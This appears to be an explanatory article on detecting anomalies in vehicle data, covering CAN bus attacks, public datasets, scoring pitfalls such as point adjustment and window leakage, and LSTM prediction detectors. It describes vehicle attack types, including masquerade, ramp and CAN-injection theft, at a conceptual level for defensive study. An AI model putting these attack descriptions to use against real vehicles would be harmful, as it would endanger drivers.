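# Detecting anomalies in autonomous vehicle data with LSTMs, convolutional networks, autoencoders and one-class SVMs

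## What is an anomaly in vehicle data, and how can normal behaviour be learned?

An anomaly in vehicle data is a sensor reading, message, image or sequence that departs from the normal behaviour a model has learned. Anomaly detection looks for these in the data that a car's computers act on. The research covers two overlapping kinds of vehicle: automated vehicles, which do some or all of the driving themselves, and connected vehicles, which exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment.

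Suppose an automated car is following another on a motorway, and the reported speed of the car in front falls from 100 to 70 km/h within a second. A sensor could be faulty, somebody could have sent a false message, or the driver in front could be braking hard. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2019), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, point out that accepting a false reading or discarding a true one can kill. In the first case, the following car plans its path on bad information, and in the second, it fails to brake for a car that is braking. The speed reading alone doesn't show what happened, because a car braking near the limit of its tyres' grip on a dry road can lose 30 km/h in a second. Wang and colleagues conclude that a car needs information about the surrounding traffic to tell a real event from a fault or an attack.

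An alarm indicates that data has departed from normal but does not identify the cause. *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Baccari, Hadded and colleagues, 2024) lists technical faults, cyberattacks and bad weather as sources of anomalous sensor data. Researchers have mostly focused on attacks. Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 studies of anomaly detection in vehicles and found that 102 concentrated on security, 64 on safety and 36 on both.

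### The data a detector works on

The largest share of the research concerns the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), the shared wiring on which a vehicle's control units exchange short messages. A control unit is a small computer that runs one part of the car, such as the engine or the anti-lock brakes. Each message has an 11-bit identifier and a payload of up to 8 bytes, and messages with the same identifier usually go out at a fixed rate. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a control unit that sends engine speed, vehicle speed and the odometer reading together every 0.05 seconds, and sends the accelerator and brake pedal angles under another identifier every 0.01 seconds. All units on the bus receive every message, and the protocol has no way to verify who sent it.

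Because messages are sent at a fixed rate, their timing can reveal some attacks. An attacker who adds messages makes an identifier appear too often, and one who silences a control unit makes its identifiers disappear. A masquerade attack avoids both signs because the false messages replace the control unit's real ones and keep the same timing. To catch it, a detector generally has to examine the payload or a physical trace of the sender, such as voltage. Payloads are hard to interpret because manufacturers keep secret which bits encode which signal and change the encoding from model to model. Many researchers have therefore worked on timing, or on the payload as a string of bits with unknown meaning. Of 30 papers from 2018 or earlier that Verma and colleagues tallied, 14 used timing, 6 used undecoded payloads and only 3 used decoded signals.

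Decoded signals are one form of sensor data: series of speeds, accelerations, temperatures, fuel levels and so on. The relation between two series can be more telling than either alone. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) gives the case of a fuel injection rate that does not match the engine speed, which points to a failing sensor even if both values look ordinary. Its authors also recorded a car with low tyre pressure, since a soft tyre might show up as a difference between wheel speeds, but they left the analysis to others. Wang and colleagues list five forms that a bad sensor signal can take:

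- a "short", meaning one abrupt jump between two successive readings
- noise, a rise in the variance over many readings
- bias, a constant offset that lasts for a while
- gradual drift, in which small errors add up to a large one
- missing data

A connected car also receives data that it did not measure, such as the basic safety message, a short report of position, speed and acceleration that connected vehicles broadcast to each other. According to *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications* (McGurrin, 2012), the message also contains heading, steering wheel angle and vehicle size, and is sent about ten times a second. Apart from a few seconds of path history, each message describes only the present, so a receiving car has to store earlier messages to judge whether a neighbour's speed makes sense over time.

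Two further kinds of data, trajectories and camera images, describe the world outside the car. A trajectory is the path of a nearby road user over time, which the car's software works out from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser). *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) tests whether a model that has learned ordinary traffic can detect driving that people have marked as abnormal. It uses real trajectories and detailed road maps from Argoverse, a public driving dataset. In camera images, the anomaly is often an object that was missing from the recognition software's training data. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) treats "anomaly" and "corner case" as synonyms and uses a ranking by difficulty that runs from single pixels, the easiest level, through changes of domain such as new weather, unknown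 objects and unusual scenes, to whole scenarios.

Bogdoll and colleagues leave sensor faults and deliberate attacks out of their survey, but "anomaly" can refer to these as well as to unusual events on the road. In CAN or basic safety messages, an alarm usually means that the data may be false and should be distrusted. In images and trajectories, the data are usually accurate but show something unusual, so the car should use them and slow down. The braking car on the motorway is a hard case because the same reading could be false data or a real event, and the two call for opposite responses.

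### Point, contextual and sequence anomalies

A second way to sort anomalies is by how much data one needs to see to recognise them. The standard definitions come from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey that covers fields from credit card fraud to spacecraft.

A point anomaly is a single reading that stands out from all others, such as a speed of 400 km/h from a family car. A contextual anomaly is a reading that would be normal in other circumstances. An engine speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute is normal in a car pulling onto a motorway, but odd in one that has been standing at a red light with nobody touching the accelerator. A sequence anomaly, which Chandola and colleagues call "collective", is a run of readings that are individually acceptable but abnormal together. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues,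 2024) gives the example of two successive speeds that imply more acceleration than the car is capable of. Speeds of 50 km/h and 90 km/h are both plausible, but going from one to the other in a tenth of a second would take more than eleven times the acceleration of gravity. Another example is a speed sensor that freezes at 63 km/h for two minutes.

Researchers define these categories differently. Özdemir and colleagues use only point and collective anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) counts contextual anomalies as point anomalies, but notes that other researchers merge them with collective ones because both depend on what happened before and after. The labels matter little for the design of a detector. It matters more that a fixed limit on each reading will catch the 400 km/h speed but miss every other example in the paragraph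 above. Gradual drift is the extreme case because every step is small, and a detector that looks back one second will probably miss an error that builds up over a minute.

### Training on normal data only

An engineer could write some rules for normal behaviour by hand, such as a limit on acceleration. But a car produces hundreds of signals whose relations shift with speed, gear, gradient and weather, and only the manufacturer knows what the bits in many of them mean. The usual alternative is for a model to learn the regularities from recordings. In one-class training, those recordings contain only normal data. The procedure has five steps.

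1. Collect normal data. The recording has to cover the situations in which the detector will work. For their own dataset, Verma and colleagues recorded about three hours of attack-free data from one car during varied activities. They criticise an earlier public dataset that has only 60 to 90 seconds per vehicle, which they consider probably too little for training, let alone for measuring false alarms.
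2. Cut the recording into windows. A window is a fixed-length stretch of consecutive readings given to a model as one input. At ten readings a second, a window of 50 readings lasts five seconds, and with four signals it holds 200 numbers. Windows commonly overlap: if each one starts a single reading after the last, an hour of driving yields 35,951 of them.
3. Fit a model to the windows. Its training task varies with the method. It might have to predict the next reading, for instance, or reproduce the window from a compressed version.
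4. Compute an anomaly score. This is the number *s*(*x*) that the detector gives to a window *x*; higher means less like the normal training data. For a model that predicts the next reading, the score can be the squared difference between the prediction and the reading that arrived.
5. Set a threshold, the score above which an alarm is raised. The engineer runs the model on normal data held out from training and picks a value *τ* that few of those scores exceed. In use, the detector gives an alarm whenever *s*(*x*) > *τ*.

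The last step uses held-out data because a model fits the windows it trained on better than new ones, so a threshold set on the training scores would be too low and cause too many false alarms. If *τ* is set so that 99% of held-out normal scores fall below it, about 1% of normal windows will still exceed it. At ten windows a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Raising *τ* reduces false alarms but lets more real anomalies go undetected.

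The names for this kind of training are inconsistent. Chandola and colleagues call it "semisupervised" because someone must confirm that the training data are normal, and they reserve "unsupervised" for methods that need no training data. The 2022 trajectory benchmark uses "unsupervised" for a model that learns from real traffic without anomaly labels. Nobody has checked every trajectory, so the method depends on abnormal driving being too rare to affect the model much. If a fault or attack appears in the training data often enough, the model will learn it as normal.

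### Why not train on anomalies?

A supervised classifier, by contrast, is trained on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data. With many examples of an attack, it can learn what separates that attack from ordinary traffic. It can also identify the type of attack, which a one-class detector cannot do. However, examples of attacks are hard to get.

Real anomalies are rare. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021) observes that driving datasets lack abnormal situations despite many hours of recordings, and the researchers had to build a simulation to obtain some. Producing anomalies on purpose is expensive and sometimes dangerous. To record attacks on a real car, Verma and colleagues used a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. They warn that an experiment can permanently disable a control unit, and that manufacturers may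 object to publication.

Even a large collection of known anomalies would be incomplete, since parts fail in ways nobody has recorded and attackers change their methods. Solaas and colleagues describe the same weakness in older security systems that compare traffic with a list of known attacks, where a small change to an attack is enough to avoid a match. Some researchers inject artificial anomalies into normal recordings and train on those, but the classifier then learns to recognise the injected kind.

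One-class training needs no list of known anomalies, but it does need a definition of normal behaviour. Chandola and colleagues stress that it is very hard to define a region that covers every kind of normal behaviour, that the region's boundary is seldom sharp, and that normal behaviour changes over time. A model trained on dry summer roads may treat the first snowfall as an anomaly. An attacker can also try to make false data look normal. For driving scenes, *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of defining normal behaviour by providing a formal definition of normality and training data that comply with it. This is easier for a benchmark that sets its own conditions than for a car that has to work in all seasons. On balance, the case for one-class training is strong for unknown threats, but weaker for common, well-documented faults that are worth identifying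 by type.

### Four families of method

Four types of method are common in this literature, and they differ in what they learn about normal data. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, and it typically learns to predict the next value in a series. A CNN (convolutional neural network) learns small filters that it slides over a series or an image to detect local patterns. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress normal data and reconstruct it, so it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. A one-class SVM (support vector machine) learns a boundary around most of the normal data.

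These four categories can overlap. "LSTM" and "CNN" describe the layers of a network, while "autoencoder" describes a task, reconstructing the input, that a network with almost any kind of layer can perform. Researchers have built autoencoders from both LSTM and convolutional layers. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes an earlier autoencoder made of LSTM layers for robot sensor signals, and another that uses convolutions to reconstruct the trajectories of interacting vehicles. Özdemir and colleagues describe both kinds for CAN bus data. CANet feeds the signals of each identifier into its own LSTM and then reconstructs them all together, while CANShield combines several convolutional autoencoders. An autoencoder's results may therefore depend as much on its layers as on the use of reconstruction.

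A review by Solaas and colleagues gives a fairly good picture of how often researchers used each family of methods up to 2023. In September of that year, they searched five databases for work from the preceding decade and narrowed 2,160 results to 203 studies. LSTMs appeared in 41 of them, CNNs in 21, autoencoders in 13 and one-class SVMs in 9. Another 10 used an unspecified type of deep learning. These five counts add up to 94 but cover 91 articles according to the review, so nearly every study was counted under only one method category, which hides most of the overlap. The CAN bus was the data source in 78 studies, vehicle sensors in 27 and images in 26.

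The counts measure popularity, which is a poor guide to performance. They also omit supervised detectors, which the review excluded by design, although Özdemir and colleagues found many LSTMs and CNNs used as supervised classifiers. The counts also predate the more recent interest in transformers, the networks behind current language models, which weigh all parts of a sequence against each other. *Temporal transformer CAN encoder with federated lightweight heads for anomaly detection* (2026) applies a transformer to CAN messages and lets several vehicles improve a shared model without exchanging their raw data.

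The data used in this research has become more realistic. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection for Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity and Safety*, published by Rajbahadur, Malton and colleagues in 2018, found that 37 of 65 papers relied on simulated data. In the later review, 136 of the 203 studies used training data from real vehicles, 50 used simulated data and 15 used a mixture, although the anomalies in the real data were often artificial.

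However, the "real vehicles" in these studies are seldom self-driving. None of the 203 studies tied its data or its detector to a level on the standard scale of automation, which runs from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5 (the car needs no driver under any conditions), though one described its model as built for "highly automated" vehicles. Researchers who record CAN traffic from a real vehicle usually plug into the diagnostic port that most cars have, so much of this evidence comes from ordinary cars driven by people.

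This may not matter much for the timing of CAN messages, since an automated car can use the same kind of bus to command its brakes and steering. It matters more for signals that reflect driving style. A model that has learned how people use the pedals would need a new threshold for software that brakes differently. Solaas and colleagues expect that at higher levels of automation the emphasis will shift from the driver's behaviour to the sensors, the decision-making software and the communication links.

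## Where do the test data come from, and how are detectors scored?

Researchers usually have to make the anomalies on which they test a detector. Of the 203 studies that Solaas and colleagues reviewed, only 11 used anomalies that had arisen on their own, and most of those concerned road surfaces. The studies obtained their anomalies in these ways (the counts add up to 202):

| How the anomalies arose | Studies |
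|---|---|
| Random injection into normal recordings | 48 |
| Attacks carried out during recording | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| Generated anomalies | 24 |
| Real anomalies | 11 |
| No explanation given | 50 |

Collections of real faults, such as EngineAD for car engines, are rare. In a quarter of the studies, a reader can't tell whether the anomalies resemble anything that would happen to a car.

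Verma and colleagues call an attack real if somebody tampered with the messages on a working bus, and simulated if somebody edited the recording afterwards. Editing is cheap and safe, but it leaves out side effects, such as the small delays that an extra message causes to other messages on a real bus. An edited recording also can't show whether the car would have reacted to the false message.

### The CAN bus datasets

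Researchers often test CAN detectors on three public datasets: Car-Hacking, SynCAN and ROAD. Between them, these contain masquerade attacks and four cruder kinds:

- Denial of service: the attacker floods the bus with messages that have the identifier 0. Lower identifiers have priority, so the car's own messages can't get through.
- Fuzzing: the attacker sends messages with random identifiers and random payloads at a high rate.
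- Spoofing: the attacker sends false messages under one real identifier, such as the one for engine speed, while the real control unit goes on sending its own.
- Suspension: the attacker silences a control unit.

The table gives the size and contents of each dataset, as Verma and colleagues describe them.

| | Car-Hacking (2018) | SynCAN (2019) | ROAD (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One Hyundai Sonata | Computer-generated signals from Bosch | One unnamed car from the mid-2010s |
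| Total length | 7 h 38 min | 24 h 45 min | 3 h 27 min |
| Format | Raw messages | Decoded signals | Raw messages, many also decoded |
| Attacks | Denial of service, fuzzing, gear spoofing, engine-speed spoofing | Spoofing, suspension, masquerade | Fuzzing, spoofing, masquerade, an accelerator attack |
| Real or simulated | Real | Simulated | Real, except the masquerade attacks |

The Car-Hacking dataset comes from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab in South Korea. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that it contains about 16.6 million messages, of which 988,872 come from the attack-free recording. The car sends roughly 2,000 messages a second, so that recording lasts only about 500 seconds. Each of the four attack recordings contains 300 bursts of false messages, each lasting three to five seconds.

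Verma and colleagues found two undocumented flaws in the Car-Hacking dataset. Near the end of each attack recording, the bus carries no messages for a long stretch, 22 seconds in one file and around 3,000 seconds in the other three. Cutting the files short fixes this and leaves about 2 hours and 25 minutes of attack recordings. The second flaw cannot be fixed. When they decoded the signals, they found that the car was being driven in the normal recording but not in the attack recordings, so a model trained on the normal recording may raise an alarm because the car is standing still. Car-Hacking seems to be the most widely used dataset in the field, but Verma and colleagues advise against using it even to test a simple detector.

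SynCAN has subtler attacks. In some of its masquerade attacks, a signal drifts slowly from its true value to a false one, and in others the attacker replays values from earlier normal traffic. But the signals are synthetic, and the Bosch researchers called them "somewhat 'cleaner'" than real ones. They also intended all the attack-free data for training, which makes it hard to measure a false positive rate.

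Verma and colleagues built ROAD to fill these gaps. They attacked a car while driving it on rollers. When they sent four very different false wheel speeds, the accelerator pedal stopped working, and in some cases they had to restart the car. Other attacks sent the speedometer to its maximum, lit the coolant warning or switched the reversing lights on and off. The files for the accelerator attack record a car that has already been compromised and holds a fixed speed whatever the driver does with the pedal. They contain no false messages, so detection depends on finding the mismatch between pedal and speed.

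A real masquerade attack takes rare skills, and no public dataset contained one when Verma and colleagues published ROAD. They approximated it by running a spoofing attack, in which their device sent an altered copy straight after each genuine message, and then deleting the genuine messages from the recording. The remaining messages therefore keep almost the original timing. The car had received every message in the file, in that order, and the researchers had seen the effect on the car. This is better than writing false values into a log, but the attacks are abrupt, with the speedometer signal jumping to its maximum at the first false message. A detector could do well on ROAD's masquerade attacks and still miss SynCAN's slow drifts.

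Both crude and subtle attacks occur outside the laboratory. Althunayyan, Javed and Rana (2025), in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network*, describe how thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 by reaching the bus through wiring near the headlight and injecting messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine. The remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee required a masquerade. Verma and colleagues explain that the Jeep's brake controller switched off collision prevention when it received conflicting messages, so the attackers had to silence the genuine ones first.

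Newer work has more datasets to choose from. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT* also uses can-train-and-test, a larger dataset with nine attack scenarios on four vehicles from General Motors and Subaru. *ATHENA* (2025), which presents a detector based on a car's physical characteristics, compares seven public datasets and chooses ROAD.

### Sensor readings and vehicle-to-vehicle messages

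A common source of sensor data is the Safety Pilot Model Deployment (SPMD), a US government programme in Michigan that tested radio links between vehicles. It recorded more than 2,500 vehicles over two years, at ten readings a second. Wang and colleagues used only the speed of one vehicle, with 400 seconds of data for training and 200 seconds for testing. They treated this as the speed of a car in front, and used a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance to calculate the position and speed of a car following it. Their detector looked for anomalies in the following car's simulated readings, not in the recorded speed.

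Because no public dataset of connected automated vehicles contained sensor anomalies, Wang and colleagues injected every kind of bad signal on their list except missing data. Let *x*(*t*) be the correct reading at time *t*, and let *y*(*t*) be the altered one.

- Short: *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *e*, for a single reading. The error *e* is a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance *c*.
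- Noise: *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), for *l* readings in a row, with a fresh draw for each reading.
- Bias: *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *b*, for *l* readings, with one draw *b* for the whole stretch.
- Gradual drift: *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) ± *m* · *k*/(*l* − 1), where *k* counts the readings from 0 to *l* − 1. The final error *m* is a random number between 0 and *c*, and a coin flip decides the sign.

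At each time step, the program can start an anomaly in any sensor that does not already have one. It picks one of the four kinds with equal probability. Every kind except the short anomaly also gets a random duration of up to 20 readings. The longest gradual drift therefore lasts two seconds, which makes it much easier to detect than an error that builds up over a minute.

The researcher's choice of *c*, which sets the size of the errors in the test data, has a large effect on the score. Wang and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.05. One of the methods they tested was a standard statistical test on the prediction errors of a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts a vehicle's state from a motion model and corrects it with each new reading. Without information about the car in front, this method's AUC (a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.91 at *c* = 1 to 0.73 at *c*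 = 0.05.

At *c* = 0.05, about a third of the speed biases are smaller than 0.1 metres per second. An error that small would hardly affect the car's driving, but it still counts as a miss if the detector doesn't flag it.

Many researchers test detectors for vehicle-to-vehicle messages on VeReMi, a simulated dataset in which some vehicles broadcast false positions. A detector checks whether a reported position is plausible, for example by comparing it with the sender's earlier messages. Solaas and colleagues mistakenly list VeReMi as an image dataset.

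### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a test set has 10,000 readings, of which 500 are anomalous. A detector that never raises an alarm classifies the other 9,500 correctly, so its accuracy is 95% even though it misses every anomaly.

More informative measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are anomalies that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomalies that it misses. False positives (FP) are normal readings that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are normal readings that it leaves alone. From these come:

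- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all readings
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies caught
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal readings wrongly flagged
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high

The table compares the detector that flags nothing with one that flags everything and one that catches 400 of the 500 anomalies but raises 190 false alarms.

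| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags every reading | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Catches 400, with 190 false alarms | 97.1% | 67.8% | 80% | 2% | 0.73 |

The useful detector's accuracy is only about two percentage points higher than the silent one's. F1 separates them clearly, but it depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. If the useful detector's recall stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 2%, but 4,000 of the 10,000 readings are anomalous, precision rises to 96% and F1 to 0.87. If only 5 are anomalous, the detector catches 4 of them and raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to 2%. Attacks and faults are far rarer on the road than in most test sets, so a detector with a high F1 on a test set full of attacks may still be wrong nearly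 every time it raises an alarm in use. False alarms per hour would be a more practical measure for a car on the road.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve, avoids this by covering every threshold. The researcher moves the threshold from its highest value to its lowest, plots recall against the false positive rate, and measures the area beneath the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal reading, with ties counting as half. AUC is therefore useful for comparing two scoring methods, but an engineer still has to pick a threshold, and AUC gives as much weight to thresholds that would flag half of all normal readings as to ones the engineer might use.

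Published results can also contain errors in the counts. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tried to reproduce a CAN detector and found that the published table appeared to have swapped true positives and true negatives. Its developers confirmed the inconsistency, but by then their paper had been widely cited. For the useful detector in the table above, such a swap would leave accuracy unchanged but raise precision from 68% to 98% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.98.

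### Why near-perfect scores on Car-Hacking separate methods poorly

Solaas and colleagues list scores of 100% on Car-Hacking's denial-of-service attack for three very different methods: an LSTM, a statistical method, and nearest neighbours, which compares an input with the most similar examples in the training data. The original papers only partly support these scores.

The statistical method comes from *Intrusion Detection System CAN-Bus In-Vehicle Networks Based on the Statistical Characteristics* (Khan, Lim and Kim, 2023). It was 99.64% accurate on denial of service and 100% accurate on fuzzing. The nearest-neighbour entry refers to *An Association Rules-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection on CAN-bus* (2023), in which D'Angelo and Ficco describe their method as learning rules about which messages go together, using only attack-free messages. Solaas and colleagues give three different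 lists of the attacks on which the LSTM scored 100%, so it is unclear from their review which attacks the figure covers.

Even with these corrections, the scores are bunched near the top because the attacks are easy to detect. The denial-of-service attack consists of messages with the identifier 0, which control units don't normally send, so a one-line rule that flags this identifier would catch the attack without any training. The fuzzing attack uses arbitrary identifiers, many of which the car never uses, so a list of known identifiers would expose much of it. In the spoofing attacks, one identifier suddenly appears far too often, so counting the messages with each identifier is enough to detect them.

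Khan and colleagues' method is little more than such a counter. It takes a window of messages, counts how often each identifier appears, and computes the mean and standard deviation of those counts. If a normal window of 50 messages contains 25 different identifiers, the mean count is 2. During a flood, the identifier 0 takes up much of the window, so fewer identifiers appear and one count is very large. The detector raises an alarm if the mean or the standard deviation is too far from its usual value. It ignores the payload and the order of the messages. A neural network that matches this score on the same attack may therefore have learned nothing more complicated.

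Small differences between scores near 100% may also come from how researchers choose thresholds. Khan and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the fewest errors. For windows of 50 messages, the best pair left 178 errors among 50,000 windows, which gives the 99.64%. Before the search, they counted 393 errors on windows of that length. The search requires labelled attacks, which an engineer guarding against an unknown attack doesn't have.

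Window length matters too, because a longer window is more likely to contain a false message. In the denial-of-service data of Khan and colleagues, 41% of windows count as attacked when each holds 50 messages, and 50% when each holds 1,000. Two researchers who use the same recording but different window lengths are therefore scoring their detectors on different test sets, so a gap of half a percentage point between their results can't show which method is better.

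Car-Hacking is still of some use as a minimum test, since a detector that fails on it has probably missed something basic. But it can't show whether a detector would catch a masquerade attack. Verma and colleagues complain that researchers often propose methods for subtle attacks and then test them on blatant ones, and they cite two of their own earlier papers as examples.

### Point adjustment

Anomalies in a time series usually come in stretches. One burst in Car-Hacking, for example, covers thousands of messages. Some researchers score detectors on such data using point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as caught if the detector flags at least one of them. The argument for this is that a single alarm is enough to alert somebody. But these researchers still count false alarms one reading at a time, and this mismatch can make a worthless detector look good.

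A detector that ignores the data and flags each of the same 10,000 readings at random, with a probability of 2%, flags on average 10 of the 500 anomalies and 190 normal readings. This gives an F1 of 0.03. If the anomalies form five stretches of 100, the probability that it flags at least one reading in a given stretch is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With point adjustment, it therefore gets credit for about 434 anomalies on average. Its precision rises from 5% to about 70%, and its F1 rises from 0.03 to about 0.77, which is higher than the unadjusted 0.73 of the detector that used the data and found 400 anomalies.

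Longer stretches make this worse. If all 500 anomalies form one stretch, flagging 1% of points at random will almost certainly hit it, and the adjusted F1 is about 0.91.

A fairer adjustment would count each detected event once in both precision and recall. In the example with five anomalous stretches, the random detector catches about four of the five events and raises 190 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. Adjusted and unadjusted F1 scores are different measures and are not directly comparable.

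### Overlapping windows in training and test data

Another common flaw is to cut a recording into overlapping windows and then split the windows at random between training and testing. If each window has 50 readings and starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 49 readings. With a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in the training data, so the model has usually trained on a near-copy of the window it is tested on.

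A supervised classifier can memorise the training windows and give a test window the label of its near-copy in the training set. In one-class training, the normal test windows are not truly held out, so the measured false positive rate is lower than it would be on a new drive.

Researchers can avoid the overlap by first splitting the recording in time order and leaving a gap of at least one window between the two parts. This does not always solve the problem, because the same attack may repeat in both parts. The lab behind Car-Hacking also published the Survival Analysis dataset, which has recordings from three cars. Verma and colleagues report that on two of the cars, the spoofing attack used a single random payload. A classifier trained on one copy of this payload can recognise every later copy, however carefully the researcher split the data by time, but it would be of little use against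 an attacker who sent a different payload.

A harder test is to run the same methods on other cars and attacks. According to Koltai and colleagues, four earlier benchmarks of CAN detectors used only one or two datasets each. They ran five detectors, including a one-class SVM, a convolutional autoencoder and an LSTM autoencoder, on seven public datasets and found that performance varied significantly across datasets. They point out that vehicles differ in their control units and driving conditions, that datasets differ in their mix of attacks, and that a model may rely on recording or labelling artifacts found in only one dataset.

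## How does an LSTM detect anomalies?

An LSTM usually detects anomalies by prediction. It learns from recordings of normal driving to predict each reading from the ones before it, and a large prediction error after training suggests a departure from normal. Training needs no labelled anomalies because the recordings already contain the correct value for each prediction.

### The equations of an LSTM

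The simplest recurrent network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*, and updates it with every new reading *x*:

*h*(*t*) = tanh(*W* *x*(*t*) + *U* *h*(*t* − 1))

*W* and *U* are matrices of weights that the network learns in training, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Such a network rarely learns to use readings from long ago, although the hidden state can in principle carry information from any earlier reading. Training works backwards from each prediction error to correct the weights, and every step into the past multiplies the correction by another factor. If that factor is 0.5, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the correction is left after 50 steps, which is five seconds at ten readings a second.

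Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to overcome this "vanishing gradient" problem. An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state *C*, as its long-term memory. Three gates control what enters and leaves this memory. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), which the network recalculates at every reading. Below, [*h*, *x*] means the two lists joined end to end, σ squeezes numbers into the range 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and each *W* and *b* holds learned weights and offsets.

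- Forget gate: *f*(*t*) = σ(*W*₁[*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)] + *b*₁). This sets how much of each entry in the old memory to keep.
- Input gate: *i*(*t*) = σ(*W*₂[*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)] + *b*₂). This sets how much new information to store.
- Candidate memory: *C̃*(*t*) = tanh(*W*₃[*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)] + *b*₃). This is the new information itself.
- Cell state: *C*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) ⊙ *C*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*) ⊙ *C̃*(*t*). The new memory is what remains of the old one plus the stored part of the candidate.
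- Output gate: *o*(*t*) = σ(*W*₄[*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)] + *b*₄). This sets how much of the memory to use now.
- Hidden state: *h*(*t*) = *o*(*t*) ⊙ tanh(*C*(*t*)). A final layer turns this into the prediction, and the LSTM also uses it at the next step.

The cell state lets an LSTM learn that braking several seconds ago still affects the current speed. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 60% of an entry in the cell state survives 50 readings, and the corrections passed back through those readings during training shrink at the same rate.

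The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a variant of the LSTM, has two gates and no separate cell state. It needs three sets of weights where an LSTM needs four, so a layer with the same number of units has about a quarter fewer weights. *Hybrid 1D CNN-BiLSTM with focal loss* (Malini and Mary, 2026) describes a GRU detector that ran in real time on embedded devices in a car.

### Prediction error as an anomaly score

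A raw prediction error means little by itself. An error of 1 km/h may be normal for a speed sensor on a rough road and alarming on a smooth one. The usual remedy is to standardise the error *e* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the errors on normal data (this *σ* is unrelated to the function in the gates):

*z* = (*e* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose an LSTM predicts a car's speed ten times a second, and its errors on normal driving have a mean of 0.2 km/h and a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h. If the LSTM predicts 63.0 km/h and the sensor reads 63.9 km/h, the error is 0.9 km/h. That is seven standard deviations above the mean, so the error would exceed any reasonable threshold for an anomaly.

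If the errors followed a bell curve, 0.13% of normal readings would exceed a threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.5 km/h, causing about 49 false alarms an hour. Real errors often have more extreme values than a bell curve does, so it is safer to set the threshold using scores from held-out normal data.

Slow drift is much harder to catch. Suppose the speed signal rises by an extra 0.05 km/h with every reading, so that after ten seconds it is 5 km/h too high. The LSTM bases each prediction on the readings just before it, which already contain all but the latest 0.05 km/h of the drift, so the predictions drift too. The latest increase raises a typical error from 0.2 to at most 0.25 km/h, which is half a standard deviation and far below the threshold.

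Adding up small errors over many readings could help, but an LSTM that has learned to continue trends may predict even the extra 0.05 km/h. A drift of this size looks the same in the speed readings as a gentle acceleration of 0.5 km/h per second, so the detector needs a second source, such as another sensor, to tell them apart.

An attacker can do this deliberately. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Attack Intrusion Detection for In-Vehicle CAN-FD Messages*, call it a ramp attack and give the example of a guided vehicle whose position error grows until the vehicle leaves its path.

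### Predicting the bits of CAN messages

Prediction is harder on the CAN bus, where the detector's designer often doesn't know which bits encode which signal. One solution is to predict the bits directly. In *Towards a CAN IDS based on a neural-network data field predictor*, Pawelec, Bridges and Combs (2019) trained a separate network for each of two message identifiers. Each network takes the last ten 64-bit payloads and predicts the eleventh, using three LSTM layers followed by two ordinary layers. The error is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual bits. The researchers standardised it as above, then used a bell curve to calculate the probability of an error at least that large.

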